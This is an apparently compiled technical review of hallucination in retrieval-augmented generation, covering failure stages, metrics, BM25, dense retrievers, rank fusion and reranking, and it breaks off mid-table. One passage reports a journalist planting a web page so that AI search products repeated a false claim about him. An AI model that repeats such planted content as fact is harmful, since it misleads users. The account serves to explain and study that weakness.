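# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation: do combined retrievers and reranking reduce unsupported answers?

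## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what counts as an unsupported answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering systems around a large language model. For each question, the system searches a collection of documents, copies the best matches into the model's prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the technique in 2020. It lets a model use material it never saw in training, such as a company's files or new case law, and lets readers check the answer against its sources.

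Retrieval can greatly reduce wrong answers. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial RAG products and to a model with no documents. The model without documents got about 56% wrong, while the RAG products got 2–3% wrong. The search was easy because the team had collected one web document per question beforehand, and the researchers work for one of the three vendors. RAG systems still state things that their documents do not support. A common remedy is to improve the search by running a keyword search and a search by meaning side by side, merging the results, and having a second model reorder them. Whether this makes unsupported answers rarer depends on what causes them and how they are counted.

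### From question to answer

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) ran several thousand questions through a pipeline modelled on those in industry. One was "Why is the Philippines typhoon prone?"

The system can only find what its owner has put into its document collection, or corpus. If the answer isn't there, the model should decline to answer. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) list missing content first and warn that the system can still answer when a question is close to the corpus's subject. Leung and colleagues saw this in their own system. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, the model answered New York. The documents did not give the answer, but some irrelevant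 passages mentioned New York.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, and indexes them. Usually it also stores an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Barnett and colleagues describe a trade-off in passage length, where very short passages leave some questions unanswerable and long ones add noise. The typhoon question failed at this stage. One passage gave location as the reason the Philippines is exposed to disasters. Another contained the actual explanation, that the country faces the Pacific, where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the split had left the country's name in a different passage. The search ranked the hit with the explanation too low to return, and the model gave location, climate and topography as general causes.

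The system may first reword the question. It then scores the passages against the query and returns the top k, where k is a number the builder chooses. A relevant passage at rank k + 1 is left out and has no effect on the answer. One question in the same study asked about fundraising by two companies, and every top-ranked passage concerned only one of them.

Many systems then pass the results to a reranker, a second model that rescores the short list, and put the top-ranked passages in the prompt. Either step can drop a passage needed for the answer. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants, Price or Torres, got the longer sentence. The search found the passage stating that Price got eight years, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, so the model named Torres, who got four.

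Finally, the model reads the prompt and writes an answer. It can overlook a passage, misread it, or add unsupported information. In one case, it gave a hospital patient a history of Parkinson's disease that appeared nowhere in the retrieved records. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check both this stage and the search before it, using 200 medical questions with 16 passages each. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and together they covered a third of the statements that a good answer needed. OpenAI's GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages, and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B cited little more than a quarter. Both models are now old. Their age doesn't affect the search figures, but those figures do depend on the one medical retriever the team used.

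It is hard to determine how often each stage is at fault for wrong answers. Leung and colleagues wrote a program that assigned 832 wrong answers to the stage at fault: 239 to splitting, 262 to search, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. In the 377 cases that people also labelled, the program's label matched the human one only 58% of the time, and people chose search more often (161 cases against 127). Some of the disagreement comes from the labelling rules, since the annotators picked the earliest stage that had gone wrong, while the program started from generation and worked backwards. *RAGExplorer* (2026) checks the stages in another order and counts retrieval as successful once 70% of the evidence has been found, because systems often answer correctly from part of it.

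Still, by the program's count, search and reranking together account for about two fifths of the errors, a rough estimate of the share that better search could fix directly. The same team then changed how they split documents and passed more passages to the model, and total errors fell from 832 to 534. However, the number of errors the program labelled as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. This is weak evidence, because the program agreed with people on the exact type of error only 40% of the time, but it is a first sign that fabrication may not decrease when total errors do.

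The system described so far searches only once. In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) contrast it with agentic systems, in which the model searches repeatedly and rewrites its query based on the results. A later search can recover a passage that an earlier one missed, but it can also build on an earlier mistake, and each search can still fail in the ways described above.

### Support and truth

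An unsupported answer contains a claim that the retrieved passages do not support. Researchers also call this a faithfulness hallucination, where faithfulness is the degree to which the passages support an answer's claims, whether or not the passages are true. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses another common definition of hallucination, which is plausible content that conflicts with real-world facts or with the user's instructions. An answer can meet one definition but not the other. For example, an answer that repeats a factual error from a retrieved passage is supported but conflicts with real-world facts.

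An answer can be true and still be unsupported if the retrieved documents do not contain it. When Do Rosario and colleagues checked their corpus, they found that for 18 of the 1,000 questions the collected document did not contain the answer. They kept those questions and asked each one three times. Google's Gemini product answered 53 out of 54 times, and 33 of those answers were true because the model had learned them in training. OpenAI's product answered 12 times and was right in 6, while the authors' own product, CustomGPT.ai, answered 9 times and was also right in 6. The authors call every one of these answers a grounding violation, whether true or false. Answering without support does little harm on public trivia. They expect it to produce made-up answers about private contracts or medical records, which are not in the model's training data, but they did not test that.

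A false answer can also be fully supported by its source. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, described planting an article on his own website that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not, according to his account in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). The answers that repeated the ranking were faithful to the page they drew on.

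Outdated passages can cause wrong answers even when nobody has planted false information. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and wrote questions whose answers had changed in between. When they gave Llama-3.1-70B the current passage along with six that were on topic but unhelpful, it answered wrongly 4.6% of the time. Replacing one of the six with an outdated passage raised the error rate to 15.9%, although the prompt gave dates and told the model to prefer the newest information. A newer model might make fewer of these errors, but the retrieval problem is harder to fix because an outdated passage is relevant in every respect except its date. Adding a reranker raised the share of questions with a current passage in the top five from 73% to 78%, but it also raised the share with an outdated one from 55% to 57%.

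Lawyers need answers that are both correct and supported by the sources they cite. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, scores correctness and groundedness separately. If a tool correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which has nothing to do with marriage, the study calls the answer misgrounded and counts it as a hallucination. If the tool cites nothing, the study counts the same answer as incomplete. The study also uses "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do, so an answer that faithfully follows a case from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded too. Studies that define groundedness differently can therefore disagree about whether the same answer is a hallucination.

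### Three outcomes and the rates built on them

For counting, it is usual to sort responses into three groups: correct, unsupported, and abstained, where the model declines because the passages do not suffice. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti (2025), in *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, compute four rates from them:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = unsupported / all questions
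- rejection rate = abstained / all questions
- adjusted accuracy = correct / (correct + unsupported)

The groups are less precise than the distinctions above. A true but unsupported answer doesn't clearly fit any of them, and Mala and colleagues classify both factually wrong answers and answers that the passages don't support as hallucinated.

The hallucination rate has a further weakness, which an invented example with 100 questions brings out.

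| System | Correct | Unsupported | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 72 | 18 | 10 | 18% | 80% |
| Cautious | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10% | 80% |
| Cautious, with better search | 76 | 14 | 10 | 14% | 84% |

The hallucination rate is the share of questions answered times the share of those answers that are unsupported. The cautious system has a much lower rate than the eager one only because it answers fewer questions; four in five answers are right in both systems. With a better search, the cautious system finds enough to answer 40 more questions. Its answers become more reliable, but its hallucination rate rises from 10% to 14%. Better retrieval tends to increase the share of questions answered, so to lower the hallucination rate, it must reduce the unsupported share by more than enough to offset that increase.

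Real results can look like the first two rows. On 50 finance questions, Mala and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 8% with BM25, a standard keyword search, and 24% with embedding search. But the system with BM25 had declined 84% of the questions, against 50% for the other, and adjusted accuracy was 50% and 52%. Anyone who read only the hallucination column would choose a system that had answered eight questions and got four of them right. (With eight answers, the 50% is itself a loose estimate.)

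Systems can also be scored with a penalty for errors. In the scheme used by do Rosario and colleagues, a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4. With a penalty of k points, a model that is right with probability p gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above k/(k + 1), which is 80% for k = 4. With that penalty, the eager and the cautious system in the table both score 0, and the one with better search scores 20. With a penalty of 1, which Ouyang and colleagues use, the eager system scores 54, the cautious one 30 and the one with better search 62. The system with better search outscores the cautious one until the penalty for an unsupported answer exceeds 9 points, after which the cautious system scores highest.

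### Scoring a ranked list

The measures used to test search alone do not depend on the generated answer. Suppose the corpus holds two passages relevant to a question, and the search returns four passages, of which the second and fourth are relevant.

Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k. Here recall@2 is 1/2 and recall@4 is 1. Precision@k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant, which is 1/2 for both values of k. The medical study's figure of one third of needed statements is a similar measure to recall, based on facts instead of passages, which Kim and colleagues call coverage@k.

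Mean average precision (MAP) takes order into account. It uses the precision down to each rank that holds a relevant passage. The sum of these values divided by the number of relevant passages is the list's average precision. In this list, the precision is 1/2 at rank 2 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the average precision is 0.5. MAP is the mean of average precision over all the questions in a test.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives each relevant passage a score of 1/log₂(rank + 1), so passages lower in the list count for less. If the only two relevant passages are at ranks 2 and 4, the list scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. The ideal order would put them at ranks 1 and 2 and score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. NDCG is the list's score divided by the ideal score, which is 0.65 here.

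If a reranker then moves the two relevant passages to the top, MAP and NDCG both rise to 1 and recall@4 stays the same. If the prompt has room for all four passages, the model receives the same text in a different order. If it has room for only two, the model receives a relevant passage that would otherwise have been left out. The same rise in NDCG can therefore occur whether or not the model receives more evidence.

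Ranking scores can be poor predictors of whether the retrieved passages support an answer. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the correlation between NDCG over the top ten passages and an automated faithfulness score was −0.01 across 113 system configurations, although pooling different benchmarks could hide a correlation within each. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that raising k, the number of passages retrieved, improved recall, but answer quality peaked at a moderate k and then declined. One possible reason is that extra passages make it harder for the model to pick out the relevant evidence.

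## Why merging search methods and reranking should help

A lexical retriever ranks passages by the words they share with the query. A dense retriever turns the query and every passage into vectors and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. Hybrid retrieval runs both on the same query and merges the results, because each finds passages that the other misses. How much merging can help depends on what each retriever misses and why.

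### Matching words with BM25

BM25, the standard lexical retriever, dates from the 1990s and needs no training. A passage's score is a sum over the words of the query:

score = Σ IDF × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/L_avg))

IDF = ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

For each query word, tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage. L is the passage's length, and L_avg is the average passage length in the corpus. N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n is the number that contain the word. The system's builder chooses k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, and b, usually between 0.5 and 0.8.

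Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is in a corpus. In a corpus of a million passages, a word that occurs in 100 of them has an IDF of 9.2 and a word that occurs in 100,000 has an IDF of 2.2, so a match on the rarer word counts about four times as much. The formula comes from a probabilistic argument. If a query word has an even chance of appearing in a relevant passage, and nearly all passages in the corpus are irrelevant, IDF is roughly the difference between the log-odds that a passage is relevant when it contains the word and when it doesn't.

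The fraction containing tf makes each repeat of a word count for less than the one before, an effect called saturation. With k₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence contributes 45% of the word's IDF, two contribute about 63% and ten contribute 89%, and no number of repeats can contribute more than 100%. The reasoning is that a few repeats leave little doubt that the passage is about the word's subject, so further repeats add little evidence.

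The part with b corrects for length, since a long passage has more chances to contain any given word. A match in a long passage is weaker evidence than one in a short passage if the long passage is merely wordy, but equally strong if it covers more material. A value of b between 0 and 1 compromises between these two cases. With b = 0.75, one occurrence contributes 32% of the IDF in a passage of twice the average length and 57% in one of half the average. RAG systems usually cut documents into passages of similar length, so the correction matters less for them than for a search over whole documents.

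The formula does not connect a word to its synonyms. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a passage stating that Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in the film trilogy. That passage scores for "lord" and "rings" but not for "bad" or "guy". Every other passage that names the trilogy scores about the same, and one that also calls some actor a nice guy scores higher, so in a large corpus the answer can easily fall below the cut-off. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) points out that a typing error can cause a similar failure, because the misspelt word matches nothing.

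### Matching meaning with vectors

Karpukhin and colleagues built the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) to find such passages. It consists of two copies of BERT, a small language model. One copy turns a question into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the other does the same for a passage. DPR scores the passage by the dot product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Passage vectors don't depend on the question, so the system can compute them in advance. English Wikipedia, cut into blocks of 100 words, required 21 million vectors. When a question arrives, the system only has to encode it and look up the highest-scoring passages.

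The networks learn from pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. For each question q, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −ln[ exp s(q, p⁺) / (exp s(q, p⁺) + Σ exp s(q, p⁻)) ]

Here s is the score, p⁺ is the passage with the answer, and the sum runs over passages p⁻ that do not answer the question, called negatives. The loss is small when the right passage scores well above the negatives, so training moves a question's vector towards its own passage and away from the others. In a batch of 128 questions, each question's passage serves as a negative for the other 127, so the negatives need almost no extra computation. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) explains that this method provides many negatives within limited GPU memory. Karpukhin and colleagues added a harder negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that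 lacked the answer.

A retriever trained this way should place "bad guy" near "villain" and find the passage about Sauron. But most negatives in a random batch are about unrelated topics, and a network can reject those by getting the topic roughly right. That may be one reason dense retrievers are weak at distinguishing passages on the same topic by their details.

Rare names are the best-documented case of BM25 outperforming DPR. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, generated questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" from 24 kinds of fact in the database Wikidata. At least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer for 72.0% of the questions with BM25, compared with 49.7% with DPR trained on one set of questions and 56.7% with DPR trained on four. DPR did well on the most common names and much worse on rare ones,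 while BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was.

The main problem seemed to be the passage vectors. DPR had put passages about different people's births close together, so no question vector could easily pick out the right one. Retraining only the passage network on birthplace questions about other people raised accuracy on birthplace questions from 25.4% to 72.8%. Retraining only the question network raised it to 45.4%. However, training on one kind of question did not fix the others, and it lowered accuracy on the questions DPR was originally trained on.

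Later embedding models are far larger than DPR but still have a milder form of the problem. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that they sometimes miss passages that BM25 retrieves, even when those passages contain the query's exact words. On abstract queries, BM25 did much worse than the embedding models.

Numbers cause similar trouble. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieving text by a numerical detail. They averaged 0.54 accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5, and did no better than guessing on four-digit integers such as 5678. Years are four-digit integers, and many case numbers and product codes contain them, so a dense retriever may well return the 2019 version of a contract for a question about the 2023 one. BM25 matches "2023" as it would any other word, and a document's reference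 number is usually a very rare word.

Merging the two retrievers' results does not help when both make the same mistake, as they probably do with negation. "The policy covers flood damage" and "the policy does not cover flood damage" have the same subject and nearly the same words. A dense retriever trained mostly to separate topics gives them similar vectors, and BM25 gives "not" almost no weight because the word is so common.

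### A proved limit on embeddings

Some dense retrieval failures may be impossible to train away. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers a vector needs if, for every possible set of k passages, there is to be some query that returns exactly that set. They required every passage in the set to outscore every passage outside it by at least 2γ, a safety margin against small errors. For a corpus of n passages and vectors of length 1, they proved that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

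d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages out of n.

Each set needs its own query vector, and the query vectors of any two different sets must be at least 2γ apart to satisfy the margin. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the large ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of each small one, so it can hold at most that many. If there are more sets than that, at least one has no query that returns it with the required margin.

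Ordinary RAG systems are well within this bound. With γ = 0.1, described in the paper as about standard, a corpus of a million passages needs at least 52 dimensions for sets of 10 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Commonly used vectors have between a few hundred and about 4,000 dimensions, and a RAG system typically passes on ten passages or so. The true requirement is higher than the bound, though. In an experiment without a language model, the vectors were adjusted directly until every pair of passages was retrievable, which is the best any embedding model could do. This took more than 18 dimensions for 100 passages, where the theorem requires 4. Extrapolated from small cases, the estimate is that 768 dimensions can cover every pair in a corpus of up to 1.7 million passages, and 4,096 dimensions every pair in up to 250 million.

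Real users do not ask for every possible pair, and the theorem does not show which sets an embedding model will fail to retrieve. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see whether simple questions could cause such failures. It has 50,000 invented profiles listing a person's likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Each question has exactly two matching profiles, and these pairs cover nearly every possible pairing of 46 profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect.

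The proved limit cannot fully explain these scores. The researchers had shown that 12 dimensions are enough for a version with only the 46 relevant profiles, yet the best embedding models still put less than 60% of the right profiles in the top two. Training a model on similar questions barely helped. Whatever the cause, the result shows that current embedding models have a weakness beyond rare names and numbers.

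BM25's success on LIMIT is just as fragile. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people like in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most embedding models. The score of one embedding model, Qwen3 Embedding, fell by 39%. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) added hard negatives, documents that resemble the right ones without answering the question, and BM25's recall@2 dropped to 0.21. LIMIT is therefore poor evidence that either kind of retriever is better in general, though it is good evidence that they fail on different inputs.

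BM25 can also be seen as a vector method, with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so the limit on short vectors hardly affects it. SPLADE, a learned lexical retriever, keeps that form but tries to fix BM25's weakness with synonyms. It runs each text through a language model that assigns a weight to every entry in a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 words and word fragments. Most weights are zero, so the search still works by matching words. But the model can give weight to a word that the text doesn't contain. For example, a passage about a villain might get some weight for "bad". Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, value SPLADE for narrowing the gap between words and meaning while remaining easy to inspect. Like a dense retriever, it needs training data, and so may work less well on text unlike that data.

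### When a second retriever helps

If a system pools the results of two retrievers, it loses a passage only when both miss it. If each retriever misses the needed passage on 30% of questions, the benefit of pooling depends on how often they miss on the same questions. The pool always contains the passage if their misses never overlap, and lacks it on 9% of questions if their misses are independent. If they miss on exactly the same questions, the pool still lacks the passage on 30%, and the second retriever adds computation without improving coverage. A weaker retriever can therefore improve the pool more than a stronger one if its misses overlap less with those of the first retriever.

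In practice, the two retrievers' misses overlap, and merging can lose answers that one of them found. On the questions about rare names, *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) found the answer in DPR's top 20 passages for 56.6% of questions, in BM25's for 70.8%, and in the top 20 of the combined ranking for 73.3%. If the misses had been unrelated, the two lists together would have contained the answer for about 87%. Some of the shortfall may come from the merger ranking passages too low, since the two lists hold up to 40 different passages and the combined ranking was cut at 20. Adding a weaker retriever can even make results worse. On questions taken from Google searches, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions with DPR alone, 59.1% with BM25 alone, and 76.6% when they combined the scores.

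Combining methods may also help when both have found the passage, because averaging their scores can reduce random error. *Combination and Fusion*, an undated draft chapter for a textbook on search, treats each method's score as the true relevance plus a random error. Averaging n methods with independent errors divides the variance of the error by n. The chapter derives this for copies of one method trained on separate samples of data, where independence is plausible. But two retrievers that receive the same badly worded question are unlikely to make independent errors. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance, or 80% when ρ is 0.6.

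The gain also depends on the corpus. Bruch and colleagues plotted BM25's score against an embedding model's for up to 20,000 relevant and 20,000 irrelevant query-document pairs from each of several datasets. On datasets that the embedding model had trained on, its score separated the relevant pairs from the irrelevant ones fairly well. On most of the others, the two scores together separated them better than either did alone. A company's internal documents are usually unlike an embedding model's training data, which is some reason to expect hybrid retrieval to help there.

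### Merging two ranked lists

Raw scores from two retrievers are not comparable. A cosine similarity never exceeds 1, while a BM25 score grows with the number of words in the query and has no fixed ceiling. Adding them up would often leave BM25 in charge. The common merging formulas avoid this by using ranks or by rescaling the scores:

- reciprocal rank fusion (RRF): score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rᵢ(d))
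- weighted RRF: score(d) = Σ wᵢ / (k + rᵢ(d))
- linear interpolation: score(d) = Σ wᵢ × zᵢ(d)
- CombMNZ: score(d) = m(d) × Σ zᵢ(d)

Each sum runs over the retrievers. For a passage d, rᵢ(d) is its rank in the list from retriever i, and wᵢ is the weight the builder gives that retriever. The rescaled score zᵢ(d) comes from min-max normalisation, zᵢ(d) = (sᵢ(d) − min sᵢ) / (max sᵢ − min sᵢ), which sets a retriever's lowest score for the query to 0 and its highest to 1. In CombMNZ, m(d) is the number of retrievers whose rescaled score for d is above zero. The k in RRF is a constant, unrelated to the number of passages a search returns.

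Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) is the simplest of these methods and needs no tuning if the builder accepts the customary k = 60. For example, two retrievers might rank passage A first and 40th, and passage B fifth and sixth. If one ranks passage C first and the other misses it, C gets credit from only one list.

| Passage | Ranks | RRF score, k = 60 | RRF score, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 40 | 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 | 1/1 + 1/40 = 1.025 |
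| B | 5 and 6 | 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.0305 | 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.367 |
| C | 1 and missed | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 1/1 = 1.000 |

The constant k determines whether agreement between the retrievers or a single top rank counts for more. With k = 60, B ranks first. First place is then worth only about 7% more than fifth, so a good position on both lists matters most. With k near zero, first place is worth five times as much as fifth, and A and C both beat B. A and B change places at a k of about 4.8.

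This matters because the case for hybrid retrieval depends on passages like C, which only one retriever finds. With k = 60, a passage that both retrievers rank 61st scores 2/121 = 0.0165, slightly more than C. If both lists are long, C can end up behind dozens of passages that neither retriever ranked highly. RRF still helps when the second retriever ranks the needed passage reasonably high, or when the merged list passed to a reranker is long enough to include C, so the reranker can move it up.

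Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, tuned the customary value, k = 60, while merging 30 configurations of one search engine. Mean average precision was 0.2072 with k = 0, 0.2145 with k = 60 and 0.2098 with k = 500, and they concluded that the exact choice was not critical. They included the constant to limit the influence of an outlying system that ranks a bad passage first. The other 29 lists can outweigh an outlier when 30 are merged, but two lists have no majority, so a passage that only one retriever ranks first may be a mistake or a relevant one that the other missed.

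Bruch and colleagues tested RRF with two retrievers and found it much more sensitive to its constants. They gave each retriever its own constant. The pair that worked best on datasets the embedding model had trained on was 10 for BM25 and 4 for the embedding model. With these values, NDCG rose from 0.425 to 0.451 on one of those datasets. It fell from 0.675 to 0.621 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-document questions that the model had not trained on. A larger constant reduces a retriever's influence, so these values favoured the embedding model even though BM25 was stronger on HotpotQA.

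Weighted RRF can set that influence separately for each query. In the study with the finance questions described earlier, Mala and colleagues computed the lexical retriever's weight from how rare and informative the query's words are, on average, and gave the dense retriever the remainder. BM25 therefore gets more weight when a query has specific terms, and the embeddings get more when it is general. Their constant is a small number that only prevents division by zero, so the method behaves more like the k = 0 column of the table than the k = 60 column.

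Linear interpolation takes account of the gaps between scores, which RRF discards. Suppose BM25 gives three passages scores of 20, 19 and 5 for one query, and 20, 6 and 5 for another. RRF gives the middle passage the same credit in both cases because it uses only ranks. Min-max normalisation gives it 0.93 for the first query and 0.07 for the second, which reflects how close it came to the top score. With two retrievers, there is only one weight to tune, and Bruch and colleagues found that a small set of labelled queries is enough to tune it. They also found that the type of normalisation matters little, because changing it has much the same effect as changing the weight.

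CombMNZ directly favors passages that more than one retriever finds. A passage with a rescaled score of 0.3 from each of two retrievers scores 2 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.2, while a passage with 1 from one retriever and nothing from the other scores only 1. The last passage on a list has a rescaled score of 0, so it counts as if that retriever had missed it.

Whatever the formula, the merged score is relative to the other passages found for the same query. Under min-max normalisation, the top passage on each list gets a 1 even if it is a poor match, and under RRF, first place on a list always adds 1/(k + 1). A system therefore cannot use these scores to detect when its passages are insufficient and it should decline to answer.

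### Rereading the short list

Many systems follow the merger with a reranker, commonly a cross-encoder. A dense retriever compresses the passage into a vector before anyone has asked the question, so the vector has to serve every question that might come. A cross-encoder reads the question and the passage together, in these steps:

1. The system joins the question and one candidate passage into a single text, with a marker between them.
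2. A language model processes the text in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the representation of every word draw on every other word, including words on the other side of the marker.
3. A final layer turns the result into one number, the relevance score for that pair.
4. The system repeats this for every passage on the short list, sorts the passages by score and puts the top few in the prompt.

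A cross-encoder compares words across the question and the passage, so it can, in principle, detect that a passage concerns the wrong year or person, or that a "not" reverses its meaning. *RocketQA* (2020), a method for training dense retrievers, relies on this advantage by using a cross-encoder to label training examples for the weaker but faster retriever.

The drawback is that nothing can be computed in advance, because the score depends on the question and the passage together. For that reason, Karpukhin and colleagues ruled out using this kind of model to search a whole corpus. At an assumed speed of a thousand pairs per second, scoring their 21 million Wikipedia passages would take almost six hours per question, while scoring a short list of 100 would take a tenth of a second.

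A reranker can only reorder the passages it receives, so if the short list contains 80% of the relevant passages, no reranker can put more than 80% of them in the prompt. LIMIT gives an extreme case. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles of the small version together with all 1,000 questions, and it matched every question to the right two profiles. Used this way, a language model is a very capable reranker. On the full version, though, it would have to work from a short list, and it would not receive most of the right profiles because the embedding models got barely a fifth of them into their top 100.

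Builders usually combine the two measures because merging is supposed to get the needed passage onto the short list, and reranking is supposed to move it up into the prompt. Lengthening the short list gives the reranker more chances to find a needed passage that the search ranked low, but it takes more time and adds more passages that only look relevant. The reranker can also cut a needed passage that the search found, as it did with the one on Price's eight-year sentence.

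### From better ranking to fewer unsupported answers

The benchmark *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* states the usual expectation that merging and reranking make the retrieved passages more precise, which helps reduce hallucination. This is reasonable, but it depends on a chain of five assumptions, each of which needs its own test.

1. Merging adds needed passages to the short list. For this, the retrievers' misses must differ, and the merging formula must not bury a passage that only one of them found.
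2. Reranking moves those passages into the prompt. The reranker's notion of relevance has to match what the answer needs.
3. The prompt then holds sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer. The corpus must contain that information in the first place. If a question needs two passages and the better search adds only one, the prompt is still insufficient.
4. With sufficient context, the model writes a supported answer. It must use the passages it has and add nothing of its own.
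5. Where the context is still insufficient, the model is no more likely than before to give an unsupported answer. Better search could undermine this by replacing plainly irrelevant passages with ones that are on topic but lack the answer.

Scoring the ranked list helps test the first two assumptions. It also helps test the third if the score measures whether the list contains all the needed evidence. It cannot test the last two, which concern what the model does with the passages.

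A little arithmetic shows how much depends on those two. Let s be the share of questions with sufficient context, u₁ the share of those questions that get an unsupported answer, and u₀ the same share among questions with insufficient context. The hallucination rate is then

s × u₁ + (1 − s) × u₀

Suppose, with invented figures, that better search raises s from 60% to 75%, while u₁ stays at 5% and u₀ at 30%. The hallucination rate then falls from 15% to about 11%. If the more convincing passages also raise u₀ to 45%, the rate returns to 15%. If u₀ is lower than u₁, because the model nearly always declines when the context is insufficient, better search raises the rate even when u₀ and u₁ don't change, as it did for the cautious system in the earlier example.

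## Tests that score retrieval alone

Much of the evidence on merging and reranking comes from tests in which no model writes an answer. Researchers fix a corpus and a set of queries, label the documents relevant to each query, and score the ranked list each search method returns. Such a test can show whether a search found the evidence, but not whether a model's answer would be supported.

The labels are also incomplete. Annotators can't read a whole corpus for every query, so they usually label only documents that some earlier system ranked highly, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. A new method can then lose points for finding relevant documents that nobody has labelled. *Rank1* (2025) filled in the missing labels among rerankers' top ten results on one older test. Of the unlabelled passages, 71% were relevant for one reranker and 87% for another. *BEIR* (2021), which introduced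 a widely used benchmark of the same name, found that such gaps put methods other than keyword search at a disadvantage, so older comparisons may overstate how well BM25, a keyword search method, performs against the others.

### Early results

Cormack and colleagues proposed RRF in 2009 and tested it on rankings that research groups had submitted to TREC, a series of public search evaluations. In all four sets of submissions, the merged ranking had a higher mean average precision than the best fully automatic system, though sometimes by a small margin (0.339 against 0.317 in one set and 0.283 against 0.280 in another). These results support merging in general, but they come from merging the output of many systems, long before dense retrievers like DPR, and they provide little evidence about merging two retrievers when one is much stronger than the other.

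BEIR tests retrievers on subjects they have not trained on, using 18 datasets that cover nine kinds of task, including question answering, fact checking and argument retrieval. Many of the early neural retrievers that beat BM25 on familiar data did poorly on BEIR, and their scores on familiar data did not predict how well they would do elsewhere. For a company with its own unusual documents, BM25 looked like the safer choice and a hybrid looked better still. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) gives the benchmark's standard measures as NDCG over the top ten documents and recall over the top 100. The recall figure is a fair guide to how many of the relevant documents a reranker would receive, and the NDCG figure is closer to measuring what would reach the prompt.

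Bruch and colleagues compared ways of merging BM25 with an embedding model. A weighted sum of scores beat reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) both on datasets the model had trained on and on datasets new to it.

### Does BM25 still help?

Embedding models have improved greatly since then. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026), the most detailed recent test, merged BM25 with each of five embedding models, released between 2021 and 2025, on seven BEIR datasets. With linear interpolation that gave the dense retriever a weight of 0.7, the hybrid had a higher average NDCG than the dense retriever alone in 33 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the results for BGE-small, a small model from 2023. The last column compares interpolation with the dense retriever alone, query by query.

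| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | RRF | Interpolation | Queries worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 10% / 15% |
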